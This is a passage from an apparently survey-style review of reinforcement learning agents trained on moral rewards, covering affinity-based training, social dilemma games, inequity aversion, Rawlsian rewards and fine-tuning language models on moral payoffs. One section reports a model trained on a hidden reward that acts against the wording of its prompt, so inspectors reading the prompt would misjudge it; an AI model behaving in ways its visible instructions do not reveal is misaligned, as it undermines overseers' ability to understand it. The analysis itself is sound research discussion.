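| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.89 |

The agent is less likely to refuse larger bribes. With λ = 10, it refuses 80% of bribes worth 2 points more than honesty, 40% of those worth 10 points more, and none of those worth 18 or more points more. A large λ causes a different problem. With λ = 100, the agent would take 9% of bribes even if refusing paid 2 points more than accepting, because the description includes some dishonesty.

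A common alternative is to measure the distance with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In its usual form, KL divergence becomes infinite if the agent ever takes an action that has zero probability under the description, so no reward can make that action worthwhile. With two actions, the squared distance never exceeds 1, so a large enough reward always outweighs it.

Early versions also used the same description in every situation. *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models* (2022) presents this as a way to give an agent one overall, readable tendency. That may suit an investment adviser with a cautious client, but it suits generosity less well, because an agent that shares its food 60% of the time, regardless of who is hungry, is not generous in any useful sense. Later versions let the description depend on the situation.

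### Testing the loss term in two role-playing games

*Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) proposes training virtuous agents in role-playing games, where players often have to give up something they value to do the right thing. In *Papers, Please*, for example, the player is an immigration officer who earns a salary for processing travellers correctly and has to pay for the family's food and heating. Some travellers offer bribes.

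Vishwanath and Omlin tried affinity-based learning in a simplified version of this game. According to Ghasemi and Crowley's summary, the agent chose the virtuous action more often as λ rose, and approached the frequency set in the description when λ was large, across different risks of arrest. The formula predicts the same result for any description, virtuous or not, so the experiment shows that the training works but provides little evidence about virtue. Ghasemi and Crowley add that the game had a single agent and that the results depended on the combination of λ and description.

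The 2026 study used a harder game with two learning agents, a simulated version of *Fog of Love*, a board game about a couple. In each of 100 rounds, both players choose from the same three options. An option can raise or lower a player's score on six traits, such as gentleness and sincerity. Each player has private targets for some traits, and both need 30 points of satisfaction with the relationship, which they gain mostly by choosing the same option.

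The designers described a virtuous agent as one that takes an option favouring its chosen trait with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. The table shows the share of targets the players met, how far they were from those they missed, and their average reward.

| Agents | Targets met | Distance from missed targets | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No affinity | 39% | 77.7 | 29.7 |
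| All options equally likely | 57% | 26.4 | 34.8 |
| Both prefer the first option | 68% | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| Both prefer discipline | 58% | 60.2 | 35.4 |
| Both prefer gentleness | 63% | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| Both prefer satisfaction | 65% | 13.1 | −8.0 |

Agents with an affinity for a single trait met their target for that trait in 98% or 99% of cases, compared with about half for agents without one, so the method produces the described tendency in a game with a lot of chance. But much of the overall improvement had nothing to do with virtue. Pushing the agents to choose evenly among the options raised the share of targets met from 39% to 57%. Although the options were random, two agents that both preferred the first option did better than those with a virtue, because they often made the same choice and so gained satisfaction.

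The trait names are also only labels for numbers. A player's target can be negative, such as −3 for gentleness. The method then steers the agent towards less gentle options and counts reaching −3 as a success.

The agents that preferred satisfaction met that target 95% of the time, up from 8%, and did about as well as before on their private targets. They needed a penalty weight λ of 1,000, compared with 5 for the other traits. In an example from the paper, the described probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the agent's are 0.32, 0.05 and 0.63. The loss is about 0.17, so the penalty is 0.8 with λ = 5 and 167 with λ = 1,000. A typical choice in the game changes the reward by about a point, so an agent with the larger λ has little reason to consider the reward. Vishwanath and Omlin argue that its low reward reflects a preference for cooperation and not poor play. That is fair, but the designers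 all but imposed that preference by setting λ so high.

### Courage, generosity and honesty in a commons

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) represents each agent's character as three numbers between −1 and +1, one each for courage, generosity and honesty. Stenseke based them on Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices. Courage, for example, runs from cowardice at −1 to recklessness at +1.

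One hundred agents live on an island without food. Every day, each crosses a bridge to one of four other islands, only one of which has food. An agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water, and others on the same bridge can try to save it. Agents can also beg for food or ask each other where it is, and those asked may answer truthfully or not. An agent that helps another gains nothing at the time but may need help later.

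An agent gives food if its generosity is above zero and tells the truth if its honesty is above zero. It tries to save another agent from drowning if its courage is greater than the strength of the current, c, which varies randomly between −1 and +1. The rescue succeeds with probability (1 − c)/2 and both agents drown if it fails, so on average 1 − c of the two survive an attempt. If nobody tries, one survives. A rescue therefore saves lives on average only if c is below zero. An agent with a courage of exactly 0 attempts precisely those rescues, so in this case Aristotle's mean also has the best consequences.

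After each response to another agent, the learner adjusts the relevant virtue according to its reward. Stenseke compared rewards for self-interest, for praise from other agents, and for a mix of selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents could also copy the character of a more successful agent with the same aim. The table shows death rates after 1,000 days, averaged over ten runs.

| Reward | Death rate | Death rate with copying |
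| --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | 2.45 | – |
| Self-interest | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless aims mixed | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Agents that learned from praise and blame had a death rate only about 10% lower than agents that did not learn, and the runs without learning varied so much (a standard deviation of 0.51) that the difference could be due to chance. Stenseke explains that agents praised one another for rescues and for sharing food, which encouraged recklessness and self-sacrifice in a dangerous place. No agent earned praise for sensibly staying on the bridge. The kindness bonus has the same weakness, but here the reward comes from the other agents.

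The comparison was also difficult because the population changed even without learning, as new agents replaced the dead and most inherited the average character of two others. The most self-sacrificing agents died out, and average courage fell to −0.45.

The mixed reward did best, with a death rate 25% below that of agents that did not learn. Copying role models helped agents with this reward slightly and made selfish agents much worse, which suggests that the value of copying depends on the standard for choosing role models. Stenseke acknowledges that the death rate is a utilitarian measure of success and leaves out values such as equality and respect. Each situation in the simulation also involves only one virtue, so an agent never has to choose between being honest and being kind.

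### Combining several virtues

If each virtue has its own reward, the designer can add them up, but the result depends on the units, as in the earlier mix of equality and kindness. A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for kindness and honesty. With weights that add up to 1, the balanced policy always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights would lead an agent to pick the balanced policy.

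With separate rewards, the designer can look at all three policies, which form a Pareto set. To choose among them, Ghasemi and Crowley suggest setting a minimum for each virtue. A minimum of 3 would leave only the balanced policy. They also propose an "orchestrator", a program that first enforces strict rules and then selects a policy to suit the situation. They leave open whether such designs can avoid turning all ethical guidance back into one number, and suspect that this reduction may be a limit of reinforcement learning itself.

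Another approach is to let moral theories vote. Ecoffet and Lehman proposed this in *Reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty* (2021) for agents whose designers are unsure which theory is right. The designers weight each theory by their confidence in it. One version rescales the theories' scores to have the same spread before combining them.

Suppose the designers have 60% confidence in a theory that scores three actions 10, 9 and 0, and 40% in one that scores them 0, 9 and 10. A simple majority vote would choose the first action. If each theory's scores are first rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the confidence-weighted totals are −0.07, 0.59 and −0.52, so the second action wins, although neither theory ranks it first. If the second theory's scores were a hundred times larger, a weighted sum of the raw scores would favour the third action, but the rescaled totals would stay the same.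 Rescaling assumes that a theory's influence should be proportional to the designers' confidence in it alone, even if the theory implies that the choice hardly matters.

### Finding a weight that makes the ethical policy best

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) deals with a different conflict, between an agent's moral reward and its own task. It keeps the weighted sum but calculates the weight instead of guessing it.

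They define a moral value as a set of norms together with a score for how praiseworthy each action is. The agent gets −1 for breaking a norm and up to 1 for a praiseworthy act. The praise score allows for good acts that go beyond duty, such as charity, which philosophers call supererogatory. But a policy counts as ethical only if it breaks no norm and earns as much praise as possible, so acts meant to be optional become compulsory. The researchers accept that this definition looks too strict but say their guarantee requires it.

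In their example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which costs time. It gets 20 points on arrival and −1 for every step before that. Hitting someone brings a moral reward of −1 and using the bin brings +1. Three policies are best for some weight:

| Policy | Discounted task return | Discounted moral return |
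| --- | --- | --- |
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 |
| Obey the norm, but use the bin less often | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 |

The method takes the policy with the highest moral return and the runner-up, and finds the weight w at which the first overtakes the second:

0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w

Subtracting gives 0.12w > 0.84, so w must be greater than 7. The researchers chose 7.1, and an agent using ordinary Q-learning settled on taking the rubbish to the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes. (One passage in the paper gives the weight as 0.71, at which the best policy would be to throw the rubbish aside.)

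At a weight of 7.1, always using the bin scores 2.294 and the next-best option scores 2.282, so a less exact learning method could easily learn the wrong one. A larger weight would be safer.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a suitable weight exists in any environment with finitely many states and actions, provided that at least one ethical policy is possible. With that weight, every best policy is ethical and does as well at the task as any ethical policy can. The designer can therefore calculate how large a penalty has to be, but the result holds only for that environment. If every task reward doubled, the weight would have to exceed 14. The calculation also requires finding the best policies for all possible weights, which is hard in a large environment.

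The theorem applies only if an ethical policy exists, which excludes cases in which virtues conflict. The researchers assume that a moral value contains no contradictory norms, and they set true dilemmas aside, reasoning that good arguments support every option in such cases. If one norm requires an agent to tell a patient the truth and another forbids it to cause distress, there may be no policy that satisfies both when the news is bad, and the theorem then does not supply a weight.

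## How agents with moral rewards behaved in games and populations

How well an agent scores under a moral reward depends partly on the other agents, which learn at the same time and may have different rewards. Experimenters have therefore trained agents together, in pairs and in groups. Agents with simple cooperative rewards learned to cooperate, and selfish agents learned to exploit them. Agents rewarded for equality were harder to exploit, but they often defected even against each other.

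### Pairs of agents in three games

In their 2023 experiments, Tennant and colleagues used six types of agent, one selfish and one for each of the five moral rewards. Each type played against all six types, including its own, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Each pair learned by Q-learning over 10,000 rounds. The researchers ran each pairing 100 times and recorded the moves in the last round.

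In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always cooperated. When one of them played against a selfish agent, the selfish agent exploited its cooperation by defecting in all 100 runs.

Longer training would not help the kind and utilitarian agents resist exploitation, because their rewards favour cooperation even with a constant defector. A mixed agent that gave equality and kindness the same weight behaved almost exactly like the kind agent. In further runs against a selfish opponent, the mixed agent resisted exploitation only when equality had a weight above 0.8, and then it behaved like a pure equality agent.

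The equality agent always ended up defecting against a selfish opponent, so the opponent could not exploit it. But two equality agents also defected against each other in half the runs, and an equality agent exploited its cooperative partners in 15% to 20% of runs. In the table, which compares the three games, "cooperative agents" are the utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed types.

| Result in the last round | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
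| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two cooperative agents both cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Selfish agent exploits a cooperative one | 100% | 56–57% | up to 43% |
| Two equality agents both defect | 50% | 40% | 48% |

The selfish agent had probably not finished learning in the second and third games, where it seems to behave better. Against a partner that always cooperates, a selfish agent that had finished learning would defect in every run of the Volunteer's Dilemma and in no run of the Stag Hunt. But both agents start with random moves, and against a partner that cooperates half the time, cooperating and defecting are equally good in both games, so the selfish agent has to learn which is better while its partner's behaviour is still changing. When the partner was a fixed program that cooperated from the start, the selfish agent learned to cooperate in the Stag Hunt.

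The researchers also measured equality over all 10,000 rounds, using the same formula as the equality agent's reward. In all three games, equality agents produced less equality than the other moral agents, which were not trained to produce it. Mutual defection gets a perfect equality score, so the loss comes from rounds in which the two players make different moves. Cooperative agents settle on the same move sooner. But this ranking cannot hold against every opponent. By the end of training against a selfish agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equality agent scores 1 per round for equality and the cooperative agents score 0.4.

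### Populations that choose their partners

In 2024, Tennant and colleagues moved from pairs of agents to populations of 16. They used nine types of agent: the selfish one, the four with a single moral reward, and their four anti-social counterparts. Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type and one of every other type.

Each run lasted 30,000 episodes. In each episode, every agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs were harsher than in 2023. A cooperator facing a defector got 0 instead of 1, and mutual defection gave each player 1 instead of 2. Each agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for choosing moves, and both learned from the same reward. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs.

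Cooperation was highest in the populations with a utilitarian or kind majority, where it reached about 70%. In both populations, ten of the 16 agents were utilitarian, kind or deontological, and these types ended up cooperating almost all the time. If all agents had played equally often, those ten would have produced 62.5% cooperation even if the other six had never cooperated. The actual rate was only slightly higher, so the majority did little to change how the other agents behaved.

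The speed of learning differed more. Deontological agents reached almost full cooperation very early, while utilitarian agents took much longer. Kind agents defected more and more for a period, and cooperation in their population dropped to about 60% around episode 9,000 before recovering.

### Why deontological agents chose defectors

The population with a deontological majority had the same number of reliable cooperators but only about 60% cooperation. Its deontological agents mostly chose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which defected against them every time.

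The deontological penalty of 5 applies only when an agent defects against a partner who recently cooperated, so the agent's safest partner is a defector. Tennant and colleagues call the result "self-sabotaging".

An agent that always cooperated would never be penalised, so its reward would not depend on its partner. But the program made 5% of all moves at random, and half of those were defections. The agent lost an average of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 per game with a partner who had just cooperated, and nothing with a defector. The difference was much larger early in training, when the agent still defected often. Choosing a defector also reduced the agent's payoff from 3 to 0, but its reward did not include the payoff.

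Deontological agents had the lowest game payoffs and often had high moral rewards. The anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents earned especially high payoffs in this population. A norm against wronging cooperators thus made defection profitable, although the agents with that norm almost never broke it.

Partner choice usually encourages cooperation. According to *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), researchers commonly find that cooperation emerges when cooperative agents interact more often or for longer, and that letting agents learn whom to choose can be enough to produce it. Selfish learners prefer cooperators because they earn more with them, but partner choice fails to encourage cooperation when the reward makes defectors more attractive partners. A designer could avoid this problem by training the partner-choosing network on the game payoff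 and using the norm only for moves, or by adding a reward for meeting cooperators.

### How equality agents influenced a selfish one

In most populations, the selfish agent learned to defect almost all the time. With a utilitarian majority, it cooperated more at first, but its cooperation fell to 10% in the second half of the run. With an equality majority, its cooperation stayed near 40%.

Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents, which also cooperated about 40% of the time. That cannot be the whole explanation, because if the partners' cooperation did not depend on what the selfish agent did, defecting would still earn it one point more, as in the 2023 version of the game.

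A more likely explanation is that equality agents respond to their partner's last move. They do best by matching their partner, so they have reason to cooperate with an agent that cooperated last time and defect against one that defected. If a selfish agent keeps defecting, equality agents will then mostly defect against it and it will earn 1 a round, whereas it can earn 3 if it keeps cooperating. Kind and utilitarian agents give selfish agents no such incentive to cooperate, because they cooperate anyway. The experiment did not test this explanation.

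The population with an equality majority had the highest average equality score of the nine populations, but its score stayed below 0.7. With these payoffs, a game scores 1 if both players cooperate or both defect, and 0 if one exploits the other, so exploitation occurred in more than three games out of ten.

### Two explanations for the equality agent's defection

The two papers give different explanations for the equality agent's failure to cooperate. In 2023, Tennant and colleagues said that the agent had not finished learning, and in 2024 they said that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally good for it. The reward table shows that the correct explanation depends on the opponent.

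With a partner that always cooperates, the equality agent scores 1 for cooperating and 0.4 for defecting, so only unfinished learning can explain why it exploited cooperative partners. Its behavior in the last 20 rounds against utilitarian agents supports this explanation: it always defected in 9% of runs and kept switching between the two moves in another 11%. When the researchers extended training to 50,000 rounds, the equality agent learned to cooperate fully with utilitarian, deontological and kind partners.

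Two equality agents, by contrast, both get a perfect score from mutual defection. An agent that switches to cooperation on its own scores less, so further training gives neither an incentive to change. Whether they end up cooperating or defecting depends on chance, because both start with random moves and neither move scores better against a random partner. Mutual defection should therefore occur in about half the runs, as it did in the experiment.

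Results with a fixed opponent confirm this. Tit-for-tat is a program that repeats its opponent's last move. Against it, an equality agent scores 1 a round whether it always cooperates or always defects, and it ended in mutual defection in half the runs. Tit-for-tat does not learn, so a change in the opponent's strategy cannot explain the defection.

The appendix to the 2023 paper states that the equality agent cooperated in 100% of runs after 50,000 rounds. The graph captions report this only for the three cooperative partners, and the equality agent's reward gives no reason to expect the same result when two equality agents play each other.

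In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the equality agent defected in every run against a program that always defects, so both players got 1 point. Cooperating would have given the agent 2 points and its opponent 5, so it had learned to make payoffs equal by leaving both players worse off. Longer training cannot correct this, because the formula gives equal payoffs of 1 its highest reward.

### Inequity aversion

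A formula can avoid the tie by keeping the agent's own payoff and subtracting a penalty for inequality. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed such a formula in 1999 to explain how people behave in experiments. For agent i in a group of N, the reward is

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is the agent's own payoff and the sums run over all other agents j. The weight α sets how much the agent dislikes having less than others, and β how much it dislikes having more. Psychologically, these roughly correspond to envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people.

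In the 2023 study's two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives a reward of 3 and mutual defection gives 2, so the two are no longer tied. Defecting against a cooperator gives 4 − 3β, which is less than 3 if β is above one third. Cooperating with a defector gives 1 − 3α, which is always less than the 2 for defecting. An agent with β above one third therefore does best by matching the other player's move, and it prefers mutual cooperation.

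Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted the formula to games that unfold over many steps. In such games, one agent may eat an apple now and another a few steps later, so comparing their rewards at a single step would show large differences between agents that are doing equally well. The researchers replaced each payoff in the two penalties with a running total that fades over time:

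e(t) = γλ × e(t − 1) + r(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly earlier rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, an agent that ate an apple two steps ago has a total of 0.81, compared with 1 for an agent that has just eaten one.

They tested groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing if waste fills a nearby river. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so each agent would do better to leave it to others. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

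Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games. The two kinds of inequity aversion helped in different ones:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dislike of having more | Large improvement, with two of the five agents doing most of the cleaning | Small improvement |
| Dislike of having less | No improvement | Larger improvement, even with only one such agent |

In Cleanup, an agent that dislikes having more than others can reduce its penalty for inequality by cleaning, which makes apples grow for the rest. An agent that dislikes having less can fine those who are ahead, but a fine does not make cleaning more rewarding. In Harvest, fines work because agents receive them just as they take too many apples. When the researchers delayed the penalties for inequality, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that inequity aversion works partly by giving the agent an immediate reason to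 avoid an action whose harm to the group would only appear much later.

The policing in Harvest was wasteful, since each successful fine took 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples. The formula can still make such fines worthwhile for an agent. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, if one of the other four agents is 10 points ahead and the other three are level, the agent's penalty is 5/4 × 10 = 12.5. If the agent fines the leader, it loses 1 point, falls 1 point behind the other three (a penalty of 3.75) and is now 39 points ahead of the former leader (a penalty of 0.49). Its total loss falls from 12.5 to 5.24, although nobody has gained any apples.

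A simpler experiment in the same paper shows this motive in a setting where acting on it did not protect the apple supply. Two agents sat in separate rooms, and one had twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer agent's remaining apples. Agents that disliked having less pressed it, even though they gained nothing. When agents that disliked having more could give apples away, they did so, even though this left them with fewer.

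Inequity-averse agents that dislike having more than others can be exploited, as kind agents can. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that "guilty agents are quite exploitable", and groups in Cleanup cooperated only when most of their agents had this aversion.

### A less successful repeat

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained inequity-averse agents in similar games with a newer learning method, PPO, and got much worse results. In their version of Harvest, with seven agents, the group's total return was −1,935 per episode. Each successful fine lowers that total by 51 points in this game too, so the agents must have fined each other at least 38 times per episode on average. In Cleanup, a strong penalty for being ahead made the agents stop eating altogether, because an agent that has just eaten an apple is ahead of one that is cleaning, and not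 eating is the easiest way to avoid the penalty.

They also trained Cleanup agents on a benevolent reward, which adds the other agents' average reward to the agent's own. These groups were the most productive, with about 1,530 apples per episode, but the poorest agent got nothing. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. This exploitation arose even though all five agents had the benevolent reward and none was selfish. The reward counts apples for others but does not penalise leaving one agent with none.

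With a modified form of inequity aversion, agents divided the cleaning and the apples much more fairly. Each agent estimated how well the others were doing from what it would earn in their place, including future rewards, so a cleaner no longer looked poor just before new apples grew. Each of the five agents did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, and the group produced about 12% less than the benevolent group. The method broke down when agents could see only part of the map, because their estimates of future rewards then led them to infer gaps that did not exist.

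### When agents start out unequal

Inequity-averse agents try to close every gap in rewards, even one that has nothing to do with how anyone behaved. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, tested this in a version of Harvest where five agents earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5. Agents could remove others from the game for 25 steps but could not fine them.

The inequity-averse agents with low rewards fell behind whatever they did, and the penalty for this was so large that they stopped moving. The others collected the remaining apples. With a social value orientation target of 45°, which rewards equal shares, the low-reward agents attacked the high-reward ones in particular. In both cases the formula penalized agents for a difference in their situation that they could not remove by cooperating. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware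 Gradient Adjustment* (2025) also found that inequity aversion performed poorly in a Harvest game where two of four agents started further from the apples.

Demir and colleagues propose comparing each agent's reward with the range of rewards that agent has had so far. They illustrate this with two prisoners, the second of whom gets five extra years for an earlier conviction. If both cooperate, the first gets one year and the second gets six. The usual comparison puts the second prisoner far behind, but each has received the second-best of four possible sentences, so both score 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. This adjustment, together with two other changes, made both types of agent in Harvest cooperate and stopped the targeted attacks.

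The adjustment removes a bad incentive by changing what counts as fair. An agent that earns a third as much per apple now counts as equally well off if it does equally well by its own standards. This is reasonable when the aim is to detect who is cooperating, but egalitarians who object to undeserved disadvantages would say it hides the unfairness they care about.

### Agents that look after the worst-off

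The philosopher John Rawls argued that a society should give priority to those who have least. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, turned this principle into a reward for agents they call RAWL-E. Four agents gather berries on a grid, eat them to stay healthy, and can throw berries to each other. After each action, a RAWL-E agent gets an extra 0.4 if the lowest well-being in the group rose. It loses 0.4 if it could have raised the lowest well-being but didn't.

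The agents also record their own behaviour as if-then rules, and a rule counts as a norm when 90% of the group follow it. One norm was to throw a berry when the agent has high health and a medium number of berries, and a neighbour is doing badly. A consequence-based reward thus produced a pattern that an observer could describe as a norm of helping.

In one of the two test scenarios, each agent could gather berries only on its own plot, and some plots grew more than others. The table compares the averages with those of ordinary agents. Well-being is the number of days an agent could survive on its health and stored berries.

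| Measure | Ordinary agents | RAWL-E agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by an agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Length of an episode (maximum 50 steps) | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The worst-off agent's well-being rose by half and the group as a whole also did better, so equality did not increase simply because better-off agents became worse off. The differences in total berries eaten and in the fewest eaten by any agent were not statistically significant, and the difference in episode length was negligible.

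The comparison does not isolate the effect of the Rawlsian reward. Both types of agent got 0.5 points for throwing a berry, but Woodgate and colleagues reduced the RAWL-E agents' reward for eating one from 1 to 0.8, so that their total rewards would not be higher. This also made sharing more attractive to RAWL-E agents, because even without the Rawlsian reward they gave up only 0.3 points by throwing a berry instead of eating it, compared with 0.5 for ordinary agents. Ordinary agents that also got 0.8 for eating would have made a better comparison.

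### Combining several principles

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) extended the method to several principles at once in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*. After each action, their PriENE agent checks whether total well-being, the lowest well-being and equality have improved, worsened or stayed the same. It averages the three results and adds the average to its ordinary reward, which represents self-interest.

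The test was another berry game, in which each agent could collect only one colour and some colours were more common than others. The table shows averages over 1,000 episodes for groups in which all agents followed the same principle.

| Principle | Gini coefficient | Fewest berries | Total berries | Steps survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interest | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
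| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

PriENE agents beat each single-principle group on that principle's own measure, with less inequality than egalitarian agents, a higher minimum than maximin agents and a higher total than utilitarian agents. Some of these margins are tiny. Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and do not report how much they varied between runs. Egalitarian agents had the highest minimum of all the groups, and maximin agents had the highest total.

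Oddly, none of the three moral principles came first on its own measure. Maximin agents barely raised the minimum above that of self-interested agents. One possible reason is that the extra reward depends only on the direction of a change. A utilitarian agent earns as much for an action that adds one point to the total as for one that adds ten. The single-principle groups may therefore be weak examples of their principles, which would make them easier to beat.

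Averaging can also cancel the moral signal. Suppose an action gives a berry to the best-off agent. The total improves, the minimum stays the same and equality worsens, so the three results are +1, 0 and −1. Their average is 0, which leaves the agent to act on self-interest. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention an alternative in which any negative result makes the overall result negative, so the agent would avoid the action.

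### What small simulations can establish

Behaviour in these experiments depends partly on settings that have no moral meaning. In an appendix, Tennant and colleagues changed only how their 2023 agents explored. The agents made 5% of their moves at random throughout, instead of starting with random moves and gradually phasing them out. Pairs of utilitarian agents, which had always cooperated before, ended in each of the four possible combinations of moves in about a quarter of the runs. Kind and deontological agents still cooperated.

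A likely reason is that every move earns a utilitarian agent a positive reward, so with little exploration it may keep the move it tried first. Agents with kindness or deontological rewards never earn a positive reward for defecting, so they do not get stuck on defection in this way.

Even the selfish agents did not always learn what was best for them. Against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they would have earned a higher return by cooperating, given their discount factor, but they defected in every run. Their defection therefore reflects the learning method and the length of training as well as their selfishness.

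A small simulation can still disprove a general claim by providing one counterexample. The population study shows that a norm of cooperating with cooperators does not always protect cooperators, and the Cleanup experiments show that a group of benevolent agents can leave one member with nothing. Researchers can also learn why something happened by changing one setting and running the simulation again. But simulations cannot show how common such outcomes would be among other agents or among people. The 70% cooperation rate in the population study, for example, depends on the researchers' choice to give each majority type eight of the 16 places.

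The simulations also leave out much of what makes cooperation difficult. In both studies by Tennant and colleagues, agents could see their opponent's last move without error and had only two moves to choose from, one of which always helped the other player. A delivery robot, by contrast, would first have to work out whether another robot had given way on purpose or just stopped.

The most practical result for designers is that an agent's behaviour with copies of itself poorly predicts its behaviour with others. A company that tested its kind robots only with each other would see perfect cooperation in the corridor. It would have to add a selfish robot to the test to discover that other robots can exploit the kind ones.

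## Training language models on moral rewards

A language model can replace the small learners in these games. The experimenter writes a prompt that sets out the payoffs, reports the moves of the last round and permits two answers, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A program computes the reward for the model's answer, and training makes that answer more or less likely for similar prompts. Training now changes a network with billions of weights instead of a table with eight entries, and the model uses the same weights to write letters and computer code. Training on a game may therefore change the model's behavior in other tasks, for better or worse.

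A language model also has habits from its earlier training. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. When the first player cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated in return 98% of the time, against 31% for people, and changing the payoffs made little difference. Two smaller OpenAI models built for step-by-step reasoning almost never cooperated. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested nine models in dilemmas with a moral story, and none consistently chose the moral action.

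### One small model, four rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b, a Google model with about two billion weights, on 1,000 episodes of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. They compared four rewards: the model's own points, both players' total points, a penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who had just cooperated, and the model's own points minus that penalty. The table shows how much the model gains or loses in one round by defecting instead of cooperating.

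| Reward | Opponent cooperated last round | Opponent defected last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own payoff | +1 | +1 |
| Utilitarian (total payoff) | −2 | −2 |
| Deontological (penalty only) | −3 | 0 |
| Own payoff minus penalty | −2 | +1 |

Of the three moral rewards, only the last favours answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, at least for a model that looks one round ahead. It is also the only one that gives the model a reason to stop cooperating with a persistent defector.

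The opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move. Like the earlier selfish Q-learners, the model trained on its own payoff developed a selfish strategy, although cooperating with this opponent would have earned it more. In another run, the researchers rewarded the model for its own payoff for the first 500 episodes and then switched to a moral reward, and the model unlearned the selfish strategy. This suggests a developer could correct a selfish agent without starting again from the original model.

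The prompt asked the model to score as many points as it could, even when the researchers trained it with a moral reward. A model trained on the total payoff therefore learned to act against the wording of its prompt. Anyone who inspected such an agent by reading only the prompt would expect a selfish player.

Tit-for-tat is an easy partner for a moral agent because it never defects against a player that keeps cooperating. Success against it is weak evidence of how the model would do against the selfish opponents that exploited kind and utilitarian agents in the earlier experiments.

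### Does the training carry over?

Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four other two-player games with different payoffs. The model with the utilitarian reward cooperated in all of them, including one where the total is highest if both players defect. It had learned to cooperate, which had always maximised the total in training, and it went on doing so when the numbers recommended the opposite. (The next section takes up what this implies about the model's motives.)

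During training, the models always used one word for cooperating and another for defecting. When the researchers swapped the two meanings, the models behaved differently, so part of what they had learned was a preference for a word. A Q-learner cannot have this problem because its two moves have no names.

An and Du (2026) also object in *MoralReason* that the training was long and the test games closely resembled the training game. Success in a game with a different payoff table is weak evidence that a model would behave well when handling someone's email.

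*Pedagogical Games* (2026) tested models in settings less like their training. The training again used explicit moral rewards and purely numerical games with no moral language. In interactive environments unrelated to those games, the trained models took up to 35% fewer harmful actions. This is the strongest evidence so far that training on a formula for moral rewards can influence behaviour in settings where nobody has defined payoffs.

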